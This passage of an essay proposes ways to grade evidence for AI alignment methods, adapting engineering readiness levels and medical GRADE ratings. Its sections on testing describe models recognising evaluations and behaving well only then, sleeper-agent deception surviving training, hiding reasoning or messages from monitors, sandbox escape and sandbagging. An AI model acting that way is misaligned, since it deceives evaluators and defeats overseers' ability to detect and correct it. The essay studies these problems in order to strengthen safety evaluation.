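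Gaps elsewhere put a ceiling, or cap, on the grade. The scale has six such dimensions: a clear specification of the task, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the choice and testing of the algorithm. A known gap in any of them limits the grade to 6 or, if it is severe, to 4. A system in a regulated field such as medicine cannot go above 7 without certification. The final grade is the lowest of these:

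grade = min(level on the main ladder, six caps, regulatory cap)

So a project with a successful pilot (level 7) but no clear right to use its data (cap 4) gets a 4. An average would let the pilot make up for the legal problem.

A few other rules matter for alignment research. Plans don't count towards a grade, and an unclear case gets the lower grade. A project doesn't automatically get the grade of a ready-made component it uses. The grade also depends on how much the project claims. If researchers say that a method works on language models in general but have tried it on only one small model, their evidence is graded against the general claim, and the grade will usually be low. They could get a higher grade by making a narrower claim.

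The classifier uses language models to apply the rules. One model places a project on the ladder based on its written description, and six others each look for gaps in one dimension. Program code then takes the minimum. A final model, the "chief expert", can lower the result but not raise it.

The researchers tested RAIL on ten graduate theses in robotics and computer vision, using one language model, Qwen3:32B. When the model graded the theses in a single step on an earlier AI version of the TRL scale, it put six at level 7, which means a prototype in real operation. RAIL put none above level 5. One of the six theses described a camera system that had reconstructed a single object in a laboratory, and the model gave it a 7 even though its output mentioned this limitation.

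A comparison using the same Unified scale is better evidence of the panel's value. The single model and the panel agreed on eight theses, and the panel gave the other two a lower grade. In one of those two, on detecting tomatoes, the panel's specialist in data quality found an admission, overlooked by the single model, that the validation data were unbalanced. The panel took about six times as long as the single model.

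No experts graded the theses, so the test cannot show that RAIL's grades are right. Lower grades are plausible for student projects, but a classifier that gave everything a 4 would also look plausible.

RAIL's rule for capping grades would need to change for alignment research. It caps a grade only if the description mentions a gap, and it treats omissions as neutral. This is a reasonable way to stop a language model from inventing faults when it grades. But a researcher who never checked whether a model recognised that it was being tested would have no gap to report, and would get a better grade than one who checked and found that it did.

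### Nine levels for an alignment method

*AGI Safety*, a textbook chapter whose latest references date from 2024, states that most proposed solutions to alignment have very low TRLs. It does not grade them one by one, and no agreed definitions exist for doing so. A draft might look like this:

| Level | Evidence that an alignment method would need |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have described a misbehaviour and an idea for preventing or detecting it |
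| 2 | They have turned the idea into a procedure, and stated which misbehaviour, models and uses it covers and what would count as failure |
| 3 | The procedure beats a baseline on a small model in the researchers' own tests |
| 4 | It works on several small models and on tests its developers had not seen, without spoiling the models' other abilities |
| 5 | It works in realistic tasks on models about as capable as the intended one, including models that researchers have trained to misbehave |
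| 6 | It works inside a full training or monitoring system for such a model while an outside team tries to defeat it |
| 7 | It works on the intended model in limited real use, for example inside the company |
| 8 | The finished model, with the method in place, has passed every test that the developer requires for release |
| 9 | The method has kept working through long public use, with monitoring good enough to notice if it had failed |

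Chen and colleagues' AI agents devised training methods that would rate roughly level 4, because the methods worked on small open models and on an unseen benchmark. Level 5 would require tests on much more capable models.

The statement required at level 2 matters because one method can deserve very different grades for different purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers have used it for years to make chatbots helpful, so it belongs at level 9 for that purpose. But *AGI Safety* cites the "sleeper agents" experiments of 2024 as evidence that such training can fail to remove deception a model has already learned. The method would be near the bottom of the scale for removing such deception.

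The lower half of the draft seems workable. Levels 5 to 9 run into three difficulties that spacecraft engineers mostly do not have.

### Each stronger model is a new environment

The models an alignment method has to work on keep getting more capable, whereas radiation in a given orbit will be much the same next year. Nobody can fully describe the next model before training it. *AGI Safety* lists scalability among the basic requirements for a solution, because a method may be good enough for human-level AI but fail on anything smarter. It also describes a possible "sharp left turn", in which a model's abilities carry over to many new areas but its good behaviour does not.

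If every method went back to level 4 whenever a new model came out, grades would rarely rise above 5. A grade that lasts only until the next release would also be of little use to anyone planning a year ahead.

Engineers already have part of the answer in their rule for reassessing proven technology and their narrow definition of a relevant environment. For each alignment method, researchers could list the abilities that would defeat it. For example, a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes down before it acts would fail if the model learned to reason without writing, or to hide messages in innocent-looking text. Researchers would have to lower the monitor's grade at once if a new model could hide messages, but not if it were only better at chemistry.

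Researchers could also use results from earlier models to predict how well a method will work on a new one, write the prediction down before the new model is ready, and then check it. Several correct predictions would provide some evidence for the method's next forecast, which a single good result on an old model can't do.

Neither approach protects against an ability that nobody thought to list, or one that appears suddenly. *AGI Safety* gives the example of a model that becomes so persuasive that its testers can't safely talk to it. A grade carried over from an older model is therefore a forecast, and readers should be able to see which model was tested.

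### A model may recognise the test

Levels 5 to 8 depend on tests, but Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *AGI Safety* had earlier warned that, with the techniques then available, nobody could tell an aligned model from one that was behaving well while it waited for an opportunity.

A little arithmetic shows how badly this can distort a grade. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Let *r* be the share of tests that it recognises, and *m* the rate at which it misbehaves the rest of the time. The testers will then see

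observed rate = (1 − *r*) × *m*

Suppose *m* is 4% and the model recognises half of the tests, so the testers observe misbehaviour in 2% of all the tests. The developer then applies a new training method, and the observed rate falls to 0.2%. The method may have cut *m* to 0.4%, or it may have left *m* at 4% and taught the model to recognise 95% of the tests. The results would look the same either way, and running a million more tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.2% more precisely.

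If researchers could estimate *r*, they could correct for it by dividing the observed rate by 1 − *r*. As *r* approaches 1, the correction becomes very sensitive to small changes in the observed rate. For a model that recognises 99% of tests, a single misbehaviour in 10,000 tests would give an estimated rate of 1% in real use. One more misbehaviour would double that estimate, and one fewer would reduce it to zero.

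Green's scale for signs of life suggests a better rule for moving up a level. Before claiming level 5, the method's developers would have to rule out the rival explanation that the model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. They could build tests from records of real work, so that the tests are harder to recognise. They could also check whether the model can tell tests from real tasks when asked, although a model could hide this ability by deliberately doing badly. Interpretability researchers might look for an internal sign that the model has recognised a test, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. Until somebody has tried a check like these, a RAIL-style cap at level 4 would be reasonable, and if the developers don't report one, that should count as a gap in the evidence.

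Methods for containing a model are easier to test than methods for changing its goals. *AGI Safety* uses the term "control" for preventing a model from causing a catastrophe even if it tries to. Researchers can tell or train a model to break out of its sandbox, or to slip a harmful action past the monitor, and see whether it succeeds. Because the model has been told or trained to attack, it matters much less whether it recognises the test. The model might still hold back deliberately, and *AGI Safety* acknowledges such exceptions, but it considers a model's abilities easier to assess than its alignment. The draft levels therefore suit monitors and sandboxes better than they suit training methods.

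### Nobody can wait for proof in operation

Level 9 on NASA's scale means that a technology has succeeded on real missions. Engineers can learn from missions that fail, but if an alignment method is supposed to prevent an irreversible catastrophe, researchers can't learn from its failure in the same way.

Long use without an accident is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that each use of a system has an independent probability *p* of disaster. The chance of getting through *n* uses without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true risk is below *p*, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%, which works out at

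*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

Showing that the risk is below one in a million per use requires about three million uses without a disaster. A popular chatbot reaches that many conversations quickly, so the requirement may look easy to meet.

The three million conversations may not be independent trials. Every copy of a model has the same training, so if that training has left it with a hidden goal, all the copies have it, and the conversations are closer to a single trial than to three million. If we count models instead, we need about 300 without a disaster to show that the risk is below 1% per model. A model that is waiting for a good opportunity would also have an excellent record until it acted. *AGI Safety* makes the related point that improving AI by trial and error stops working when the feedback is misleading or comes too late.

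Supporters of readiness levels can fairly answer that no gate requires level 9. A spacecraft can't be flight-proven before its first flight, and the main gate in US defence procurement is at TRL 6. The decision to release a model would likewise depend on levels 6 to 8, and level 9 would record what happened afterwards.

This helps, but level 7 already involves real use, and even testing carries some risk, as the sandbox escape at OpenAI showed. So developers would have to move up these levels in small enough steps to limit the damage from a failure. At first, they could give the model few permissions and have people check its work, then extend its access and independence. Near misses would count as evidence too. When the monitor catches an attempted breach, that shows that the monitor can work, but also that the training failed to prevent the attempt.

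Small steps only show how a model behaves when it has little power. For methods meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe, it would be more honest to leave level 9 empty and say so. Ruggeri, van der Linden and colleagues discouraged awarding the full five stars on their scale, for the milder reason that there is always more to find out. A readiness grade can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer who wants to go ahead without level 9 would need some other argument for that.

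### Four sevens and a three

Suppose, finally, that these difficulties are manageable and that a company has graded its methods fairly. It wants to let a model do research for days without supervision, and its plan needs five methods to work:

| Method in the invented plan | Level |
|---|---|
| Training that makes the model follow instructions | 7 |
| A filter that blocks dangerous requests | 7 |
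| A monitor that stops harmful actions | 7 |
| A sandbox that limits the model's access | 7 |
| A check on whether the model is hiding its aims | 3 |

The engineers' rule of taking the lowest level, which Lavin and colleagues keep, gives the plan a 3. The average, (7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 3) / 5 = 6.2, would make the plan seem nearly ready for use, even though it fails without the check on hidden aims, which has worked only on a small model in its inventors' own tests.

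Another plan, with methods at 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7, also averages 6.2. Its weakest methods have each survived an outside team's attempts to defeat them inside a full system. Someone who saw only the averages would think the two plans were equally far along.

Using the average would also encourage the company to spend money on the wrong part of the plan. Raising the filter from level 7 to level 9 increases the average by 0.4, while raising the check on hidden aims from level 3 to level 4 increases it by only 0.2. A manager whose bonus depended on the average would improve the filter, even though the plan would stay at level 3.

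The minimum suits this plan, which needs all five methods, but it can be too strict for a plan with backups. Suppose that the company adds a second way to find hidden aims, at level 6, and that either check would be enough. It can take the higher of the two grades for that pair and then the minimum across the plan:

min(7, 7, 7, 7, max(3, 6)) = 6

Like the minimum, the maximum uses only the order of the levels, but it assumes that the two checks don't fail for the same reason. If both rely on the model's written reasoning, a model that learns to hide its reasoning defeats both.

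A worse weakness of the minimum is that it depends on which items are on the list. If the company deletes the check on hidden aims from its plan, the grade rises from 3 to 7, but the model is no safer. The US Navy's short list for the Columbia-class submarine was a milder case of this problem. Somebody other than the alignment plan's owner should ask what else would have to be true for the model to be safe, and add that to the list even if it merits only a 1.

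## How do doctors rate evidence, and how reliable are the ratings?

A readiness level records how close a test came to real use, but not whether the test was a fair comparison. Doctors need a fair comparison because many patients get better or worse regardless of treatment. A treatment can be in everyday use for decades, which would earn it a top readiness level, without doing any good. Medical ratings therefore focus on whether the treatment caused the result.

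### From ranking studies to rating a body of evidence

Early medical scales ranked types of study. In 1979 a Canadian task force on health check-ups put randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, at the top. Cohort studies and case-control studies came next. Cohort studies follow people who did and did not get the treatment, while case-control studies start with people who did and did not fall ill and look back at their treatment. Comparisons between times or places ranked lower, and the opinions of respected authorities came last.

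Many organisations then made their own scales. *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reports that an appraisal of 106 rating systems found none that could be used to distinguish strong evidence from weak. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) followed that appraisal, and its working group published an early account in *Grading quality of evidence and strength of recommendations* (2004). More than 110 organisations have since endorsed GRADE. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has required its reviewers to use GRADE's summary tables since 2013.

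The older hierarchies ranked single studies, while GRADE rates the certainty of a body of evidence about one outcome. The same drug trials might give high certainty about pain, which every patient reports, but low certainty about deaths if only a few patients died. Study design still matters, but it only sets the starting level of certainty.

### Why randomised trials start at the top

In an observational study, researchers record what happens to people who chose a treatment or whose doctor chose it for them. Such studies once suggested that hormone replacement therapy cut women's risk of a heart attack by 40–50%, and doctors advised millions of women to take it. A large randomised trial then found the opposite, as Djulbegovic and colleagues recount. One likely explanation is that the women who chose hormones were healthier and better off to begin with. Researchers call it confounding when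 the groups differ in some other way that affects the outcome, and the effect of that difference is mistaken for an effect of the treatment.

A coin toss has no connection with a patient's wealth, diet or chances of recovery, so if it decides who gets the treatment, any difference between the groups at the start is due to luck. Statisticians can calculate how much difference luck is likely to make. In an observational study, researchers can adjust the results only for differences they know about and have measured.

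In good trials, researchers also conceal the next allocation from the doctors who enrol patients, so that nobody can steer the healthier ones towards the new drug. They may also "blind" patients and doctors by not telling them who is getting which treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite an analysis of trials in which such safeguards were weak or unclear. On average, these trials exaggerated the benefit by 11% when the problem was how researchers generated the random sequence, 7% when it was concealment and 13% when it was blinding. Those averages are small compared with the error about hormones, but people remember the hormone case because the error was so large.

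### How reviewers reach a rating

GRADE's guidance built up over 20 years in many papers, and Guyatt (2025) concedes in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that it had become badly organised and partly out of date. In 2025 the medical journal *BMJ* published Core GRADE, a seven-part series that sets out the essentials.

Reviewers begin with a question that names a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (Guyatt, *Core GRADE 1*, 2025). For example, they might ask whether a reduced dose of steroids leads to fewer deaths than the standard dose in patients with vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels).

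Reviewers then choose whether to rate their certainty that the treatment has any effect at all or their certainty that the effect is big enough to matter to patients (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 2*). The second option requires a threshold called the *minimal important difference*, the smallest change that patients would regard as important. If the best estimate of the effect falls short of the threshold, reviewers rate their certainty that the treatment makes little or no difference.

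How large a benefit reviewers look for can change the rating even when the data stay the same. In trials of steroids for pneumonia, the treated groups had 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole range shows a benefit, so reviewers who ask only whether steroids save any lives have no reason to lower the rating. If they decide that only a reduction of at least 10 deaths per 1,000 matters, the rating drops because part of the range is below 10, but with a threshold of 5 it does not drop because the whole range is above 5. The threshold is a value judgement, and Guyatt and colleagues want it to reflect patients' values.

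Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at "low". Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons.

*Risk of bias* covers faults in how researchers ran the studies, such as poor concealment or missing data. Under *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reviewers classify each study as high or low risk and lower the rating if high-risk studies dominate the combined result. If the low-risk studies provide enough evidence and their results differ from those of the high-risk studies, reviewers use only the low-risk studies. In another analysis of steroids for pneumonia, six high-risk trials suggested that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, while three low-risk trials suggested one day. The reviewers used the one-day estimate and did not lower the rating.

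*Inconsistency* means that studies disagree with each other. Sometimes the disagreement has a good explanation, such as a drug helping only severe cases. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) treats such an explanation as more credible if it comes from comparing patients within the same trials, and if researchers predicted it beforehand as one of a few hypotheses. If the explanation is credible, reviewers rate the evidence for each group of patients separately.

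*Indirectness* is a gap between the question reviewers want to answer and the one researchers studied. The trials may have enrolled younger patients, for example, or measured blood pressure when the decision is about strokes. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, 2025) asks reviewers to judge, for each substantial gap, how likely the size of the effect is to differ much.

*Imprecision* means that the confidence interval is too wide. Reviewers normally lower the rating by one level if the interval crosses the threshold, and by two if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. They should also distrust very large effects in small samples, so if a treatment appears to cut a risk by more than 40%, or perhaps even 30%, they check whether the trials together enrolled at least as many patients as one well-planned trial would need.

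*Publication bias* arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Reviewers can rarely see the unpublished studies, so they look for warning signs, such as a body of evidence made up of small, industry-funded trials.

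The vasculitis question shows how the steps fit together. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues set the threshold at 10 deaths per 1,000 and assume that imprecision is the only problem:

| Step | Vasculitis example | Rating so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 on the reduced dose | – |
| What the rating is about | An important reduction in deaths, since 21 is more than 10 | – |
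| Starting level | Randomised trials | High |
| Bias, inconsistency, indirectness, publication bias | No concerns | High |
| Imprecision | Interval runs from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more, so down two levels | Low |

GRADE has standard wording for each level of certainty. At high certainty a treatment "improves" an outcome, at moderate certainty it "likely" does, and at low certainty it "may". At very low certainty, reviewers write that they are very uncertain. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues use this wording to check the rating. They think "may reduce deaths" describes the vasculitis evidence better than "likely reduces deaths", which supports lowering the rating by two levels.

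Reviewers can also raise the rating of well-conducted non-randomised studies that find a large effect, because confounding is unlikely to produce such a big difference. The rating can go up one level if the treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if the treatment multiplies or divides the risk by more than five. Studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which raises the rating from low to moderate.

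An effect that grows with the dose can also raise a rating, but that pattern can mislead. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. The real cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

### Certainty and recommendations

After rating the certainty of the evidence, a panel that writes treatment guidelines judges separately how strongly to recommend a treatment. In *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a recommendation is strong when the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad ones, and conditional when the balance is less clear. Panels consider the burden of the treatment and what patients value as well as the evidence. When they advise on whole populations, they also consider factors such as cost and fairness.

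The strength of a recommendation doesn't always match the certainty of the evidence. Suppose excellent trials show that a pill prevents one cold a year but makes people drowsy. Certainty is high, but some people would take the pill and others would refuse it, so the recommendation should be conditional. Low certainty usually leads to a conditional recommendation too, though Guyatt and colleagues allow exceptions in special circumstances. Low certainty isn't evidence that a treatment fails, so a doctor might reasonably insist on a poorly tested treatment for a patient who will otherwise die within hours.

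### Do independent raters agree?

Even with detailed rules, two raters may read the same studies differently. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If two raters agree on 70% of cases and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.5.

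Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) report the most favourable result in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. They asked ten students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability for two raters, on a similar scale up to 1, rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. It rose further with three or four raters, but having pairs discuss their ratings and agree on one did not increase it.

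The improvement is large, and the working group's own members agreed little without GRADE, which suggests that expertise alone doesn't produce agreement. But everyone had just done two training exercises and used GRADE second, so some of the gain may come from looking more closely at the same evidence.

*From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) reports much lower agreement in ordinary use. Pairs of experienced reviewers applied GRADE to three reviews from their own research centre. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.44 in a review of treatments for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants, and 0.18 in one on pain after hip fractures. The researchers could not calculate kappa for a review of shoulder surgery because one rater gave everything the same rating, but the pair agreed in 58% of cases.

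Raters agreed poorly on imprecision in all three reviews, with kappas of about 0.2. They often had no agreed threshold for an important effect, and sometimes no combined estimate to compare with a threshold. They also disagreed about whether a single study was enough to raise the evidence from "very low" to "low". Core GRADE's newer instructions on thresholds and on when to drop two levels address several of these problems, but they can't remove the disagreement about values behind a threshold.

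GRADE's supporters ask raters to write down the reason for each step, though they have never claimed that raters will always agree. With the reasons written down, a reader who disagrees with a rating can find the step they disagree with, which they couldn't do if the rater gave only an overall impression.

### Do high ratings last?

Agreement between raters would be worth little if their ratings didn't help predict which findings hold up. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) tested this in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, using 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high, each with more than eight randomised trials. They ordered the trials by publication date, gave raters only the earlier ones, for example the first four, and compared the early estimate with the final one. An estimate counted as stable if its size stayed similar and it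 did not gain or lose statistical significance.

Earlier, 208 people who produce or use reviews had said how often they expected each rating to hold. They expected at least 86% of high-certainty estimates to remain stable, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of "similar". They expected at most 33% of estimates with the lowest rating to remain stable, but 54% did even under the strictest definition.

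Gartlehner and colleagues also calculated how well the ratings separated the estimates that lasted from those that didn't. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen estimate that lasted had a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that didn't, counting ties as half. Ratings unrelated to whether an estimate lasted would score 0.5, and GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

This is a poor result, but the test was narrow. Raters gave only 17 of the 160 sets of trials a high rating, so one more stable estimate would have raised the percentage by about six points. All the sets came from topics that ended up with high-certainty evidence. The test left out topics where early findings collapsed and the evidence stayed poor, which may have made low-rated estimates look more stable than they are. The final estimates also included the early trials, so they were bound to agree with the early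 estimates to some extent.

Djulbegovic and colleagues compared 207 Cochrane reviews with their later updates. The odds of a low or very low rating rising to moderate or high were about twice the odds of a moderate or high rating falling to low or very low. Nine of the 39 very low ratings rose to moderate or high, and no moderate or high rating fell to very low.

However, a rating can rise simply because new trials narrow the confidence interval. Djulbegovic and colleagues measured how much the estimated effects changed, using odds ratios (the odds of the outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it). The median change was by a factor of 1.12 where the rating had risen and 1.21 where it had fallen. Increases and decreases largely cancelled out, so the average shift was only about 2% in both groups. The effect reversed direction in only six reviews. Ratings fell in just 16 reviews,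 so the study could have missed a real difference between the groups.

Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that medicine urgently needs better ways to appraise evidence. They suspect that part of the problem is that GRADE adds together different kinds of faults. For example, a body of evidence can lose a level for poor blinding, which tends to push estimates in one direction, or for a wide confidence interval, which means the estimate could be too high or too low.

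Cochrane reviews contain few observational studies, so neither test covered GRADE's biggest distinction, between randomised and non-randomised evidence. The hormone reversal is one reason to take that distinction seriously. Another is that comparisons with past patients suggested a toxic stem-cell transplant for breast cancer improved disease-free survival by about 50%, but randomised trials overturned the finding. These two chosen cases can't show how often observational studies are wrong. For randomised evidence, the safest reading is that a GRADE rating describes the evidence's known weaknesses fairly well but predicts the next result poorly.

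### Philosophers' objections

Some philosophers think randomisation never deserved its special rank. In *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002), John Worrall attacked the common claim that randomisation balances the groups for every factor, known and unknown. It does so only on average, over endless repetitions of the trial, so in any one trial some factor will probably be out of balance. If each of 20 independent traits has a 5% chance of a marked imbalance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 traits, it is over 99%.

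The statistician Stephen Senn replied in *Seven Myths of Randomisation in Clinical Trials* (2013) that a trial doesn't need balance on every trait, because only the traits' combined effect on the outcome matters, and the confidence interval already allows for chance differences in that effect. This seems right, and it weakens Worrall's argument considerably. Worrall also argued that careful researchers could get most of randomisation's benefit by matching the groups on known factors. GRADE's defenders answer that unknown factors are the problem. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues start non-randomised studies at "low" because differences between the groups can persist after any adjustment.

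Nancy Cartwright accepts that a good trial can show that a treatment worked, but objects to inferring from the trial alone that it will work elsewhere. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), she and Jeremy Hardie distinguish "it works somewhere" from "it will work for us". A randomised experiment in Tennessee found that pupils learned more in smaller classes, but when California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, the results were disappointing. The experiment was sound, but smaller classes needed good teachers and enough space to have their effect. California was short of both, so schools had to hire many inexperienced teachers and find extra rooms.

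GRADE covers this worry under indirectness. Reviewers who compared Tennessee with California could have lowered the rating because the supply of teachers differed. But GRADE leaves reviewers to judge whether a difference matters, and to do that they need to know how smaller classes help pupils. Cartwright's objection is therefore still a useful warning that GRADE has no rule for the hardest part of the rating.

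In *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014), Jacob Stegenga rejects evidence hierarchies altogether. He argues that the quality of evidence depends on many features, which people can reasonably weigh differently, so no single ranking of methods is correct. A huge, careful cohort study may provide better evidence than a small, sloppy trial.

GRADE's defenders can reply that it lets reviewers raise or lower a rating for such reasons, and that study design isn't always decisive. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues give the example of a study that followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. They accept it as high-certainty evidence of harm without a randomised control group, because bowels almost never perforate by themselves in any given month.

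Stegenga's point about weighing is harder to answer. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe three reviews that used different cut-offs for calling a study high-risk: one serious fault, two, and three. They consider one or two reasonable and three questionable, and admit that it may be impossible to settle whether one or two is better. Hartling and colleagues, who do not oppose GRADE, also doubted that all non-randomised studies should start at the same level, since a careful study that follows patients forward in time is much less prone to bias than a simple before-and-after comparison.

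A related objection is that medical ratings neglect mechanisms, the steps by which a treatment has its effect. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that a causal claim normally needs both statistical evidence and evidence of a mechanism. Knowing the mechanism can help rule out confounding and show which conditions a treatment needs in a new setting, such as the ones California lacked.

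Defenders of the usual rankings distrust mechanisms because plausible ones are easy to find. From the 1950s, Benjamin Spock's best-selling childcare manual advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, since a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. The mechanism sounded convincing, but the advice was dangerous. This is a reason not to rely on an untested mechanism alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring a well-established one when reviewers have to decide whether a trial in adults is relevant to children.

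## Could clinical ratings grade experiments on alignment methods?

A claim that a training method makes a model less deceptive has the same form as a claim that a drug prevents heart attacks. In both cases, researchers applied a treatment, compared the result with what happened without it, and want others to rely on the difference. GRADE should therefore suit claims about alignment methods better than theorems or findings about a network's internals.

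### The clinical question, translated

The four parts of a GRADE question all have counterparts in alignment research:

| Part of the question | Medical example | Alignment counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults who have had a heart attack | The models that a developer plans to deploy |
| Intervention | A drug at a stated dose | A training or monitoring method |
| Comparison | The best existing treatment | A matched baseline: the same model with the same training, minus the method |
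| Outcome | Deaths within a year | Harmful behaviour in real use |

A full question might be whether a kind of honesty training, added to a company's usual training, makes its next model deceive users less often. Alignment papers often answer a narrower question, such as whether the training improves a small model's score on a test of honesty. Once reviewers write out both questions, they can judge how much the difference matters.

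The threshold for an important effect would depend on how people use the model. Cutting deception from 2% of conversations to 1% might be worthwhile in a recipe assistant, but a 1% rate could still be far too high for a model that runs experiments unsupervised.

### Advantages over a clinical trial

Doctors randomise because no two patients are alike. Alignment researchers can copy a model, train one copy with the method and leave the other alone. The copies start out identical, whereas randomised groups of patients can still differ by chance, so this kind of experiment should start at "high". "Low" is a fairer starting level for a comparison between a company's new model and last year's, because the two differ in size, data and much else, any of which could explain an improvement.

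Researchers also fully control the treatment in alignment experiments. Guyatt describes a trial of nortriptyline, a drug meant to help people stop smoking, in which only 59% of the treated group were still taking it after four weeks, so the trial was only indirect evidence about people who do take the drug. A model always receives the full treatment. Other laboratories can also repeat the treatment exactly if its inventors publish their code. In contrast, researchers described cardiac rehabilitation so poorly that many hospitals offered something substantially different from what had worked in trials.

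Repeats also take little time and computing power. Each attempt by Chen and colleagues' AI agents took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. But repeats help only if researchers repeat the right thing.

### Training runs are the patients

Surgeons faced the problem of imprecision when they began to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that after *n* independent cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, at 95% confidence. The same rule applies to a chatbot that has been used without accidents.

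Even 300 clean trials allow a failure rate of about 1%. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used average about 200 test examples, so a perfect score on one of that size would still allow a failure rate of 1.5%.

The rule assumes the trials are independent, but a hundred rewordings of one question are not independent. Chen and colleagues allow for this when they check whether a benchmark is large enough. If a template generated the questions, they count the underlying scenarios rather than every variation.

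All the prompts given to one model test the same training run. When a claim is about an alignment method, each training run is like a patient, and the prompts are like repeated measurements of that patient. A doctor who gave one patient a drug and measured their blood pressure 10,000 times would know that patient's blood pressure very well, but would learn little about how the drug affects other people.

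Training runs can differ a lot by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this variation in 150 small models. They pretrained three models (pretraining is the long first stage of training) on each of 25 datasets, then safety-trained two copies of each with the examples in different orders. They measured how often each model's safeguards failed. The choice of data explained 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run 32%, and the order of examples in safety training 19%. The estimates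 are rough, but they suggest that about half of the variance came from chance differences between runs on the same data.

Which prompts a model failed on also depended on its pretraining run. Two models from the same run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was 0.81 for models from different runs on the same data. A list of one model's failures is therefore a less reliable guide to a successor from a new pretraining run, even if the developer keeps the same data and safety training.

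A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that models trained with a method misbehave on 10% of prompts on average, and that chance differences between runs have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With *k* runs and *m* prompts for each run, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimated average) is

standard error = √(3² / *k* + 900 / (*k* × *m*)) percentage points

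The 900 is 10 × 90, the variance of a single yes-or-no result. One run tested on 10,000 prompts gives a standard error of 3.0 points, and testing it on a million prompts would still give 3.0. Five runs tested on 200 prompts each, 1,000 in total, give a standard error of 1.6 points.

A company that plans to release the model it tested has less need for extra training runs. Its results only have to apply to that model, so it can use the number of prompts as its sample size, provided that the prompts are independent and resemble real use. Researchers who recommend a method to others have to use the number of training runs.

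Few alignment researchers can afford many training runs. *DACE* (2026), a paper on safety training, trained one of its three models from three different seeds and relied mostly on single runs elsewhere. The main safety gains were far larger than the variation between seeds, but some smaller differences from a rival method turned out to be noise. *SHARD* (2026) drew new answers from its seven trained models because retraining them was too expensive, and it acknowledges that this doesn't replace retraining. A GRADE reviewer could lower the rating for imprecision in such cases, unless the effect is much larger than any plausible difference between runs.

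### Who tests, and against what

Developers often test their own methods on their own models, and outsiders seldom check the results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie assessed the papers alone. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28%, so outside checks could be more common than in this sample, but they are probably not the norm.

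A developer's interests can affect a result without any false data, through the choice of comparison. Guyatt cites a review of 49 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Seven began enrolling patients in a control group after an earlier trial had shown that a better treatment existed. Drug companies were the main funders of all seven. An alignment researcher who compares a new method only with an untrained model makes a similar choice. The comparison shows whether the method is better than nothing, but a developer who already uses another method needs to know whether the new one improves on it.

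Failed experiments can also easily go unreported. Investigators could count the missing antidepressant trials because companies had registered them with a regulator, but a laboratory can start and abandon a training run without telling anyone. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this within their own project by requiring each agent to describe its method in a short paper before training began. Nobody could change the description after seeing the results.

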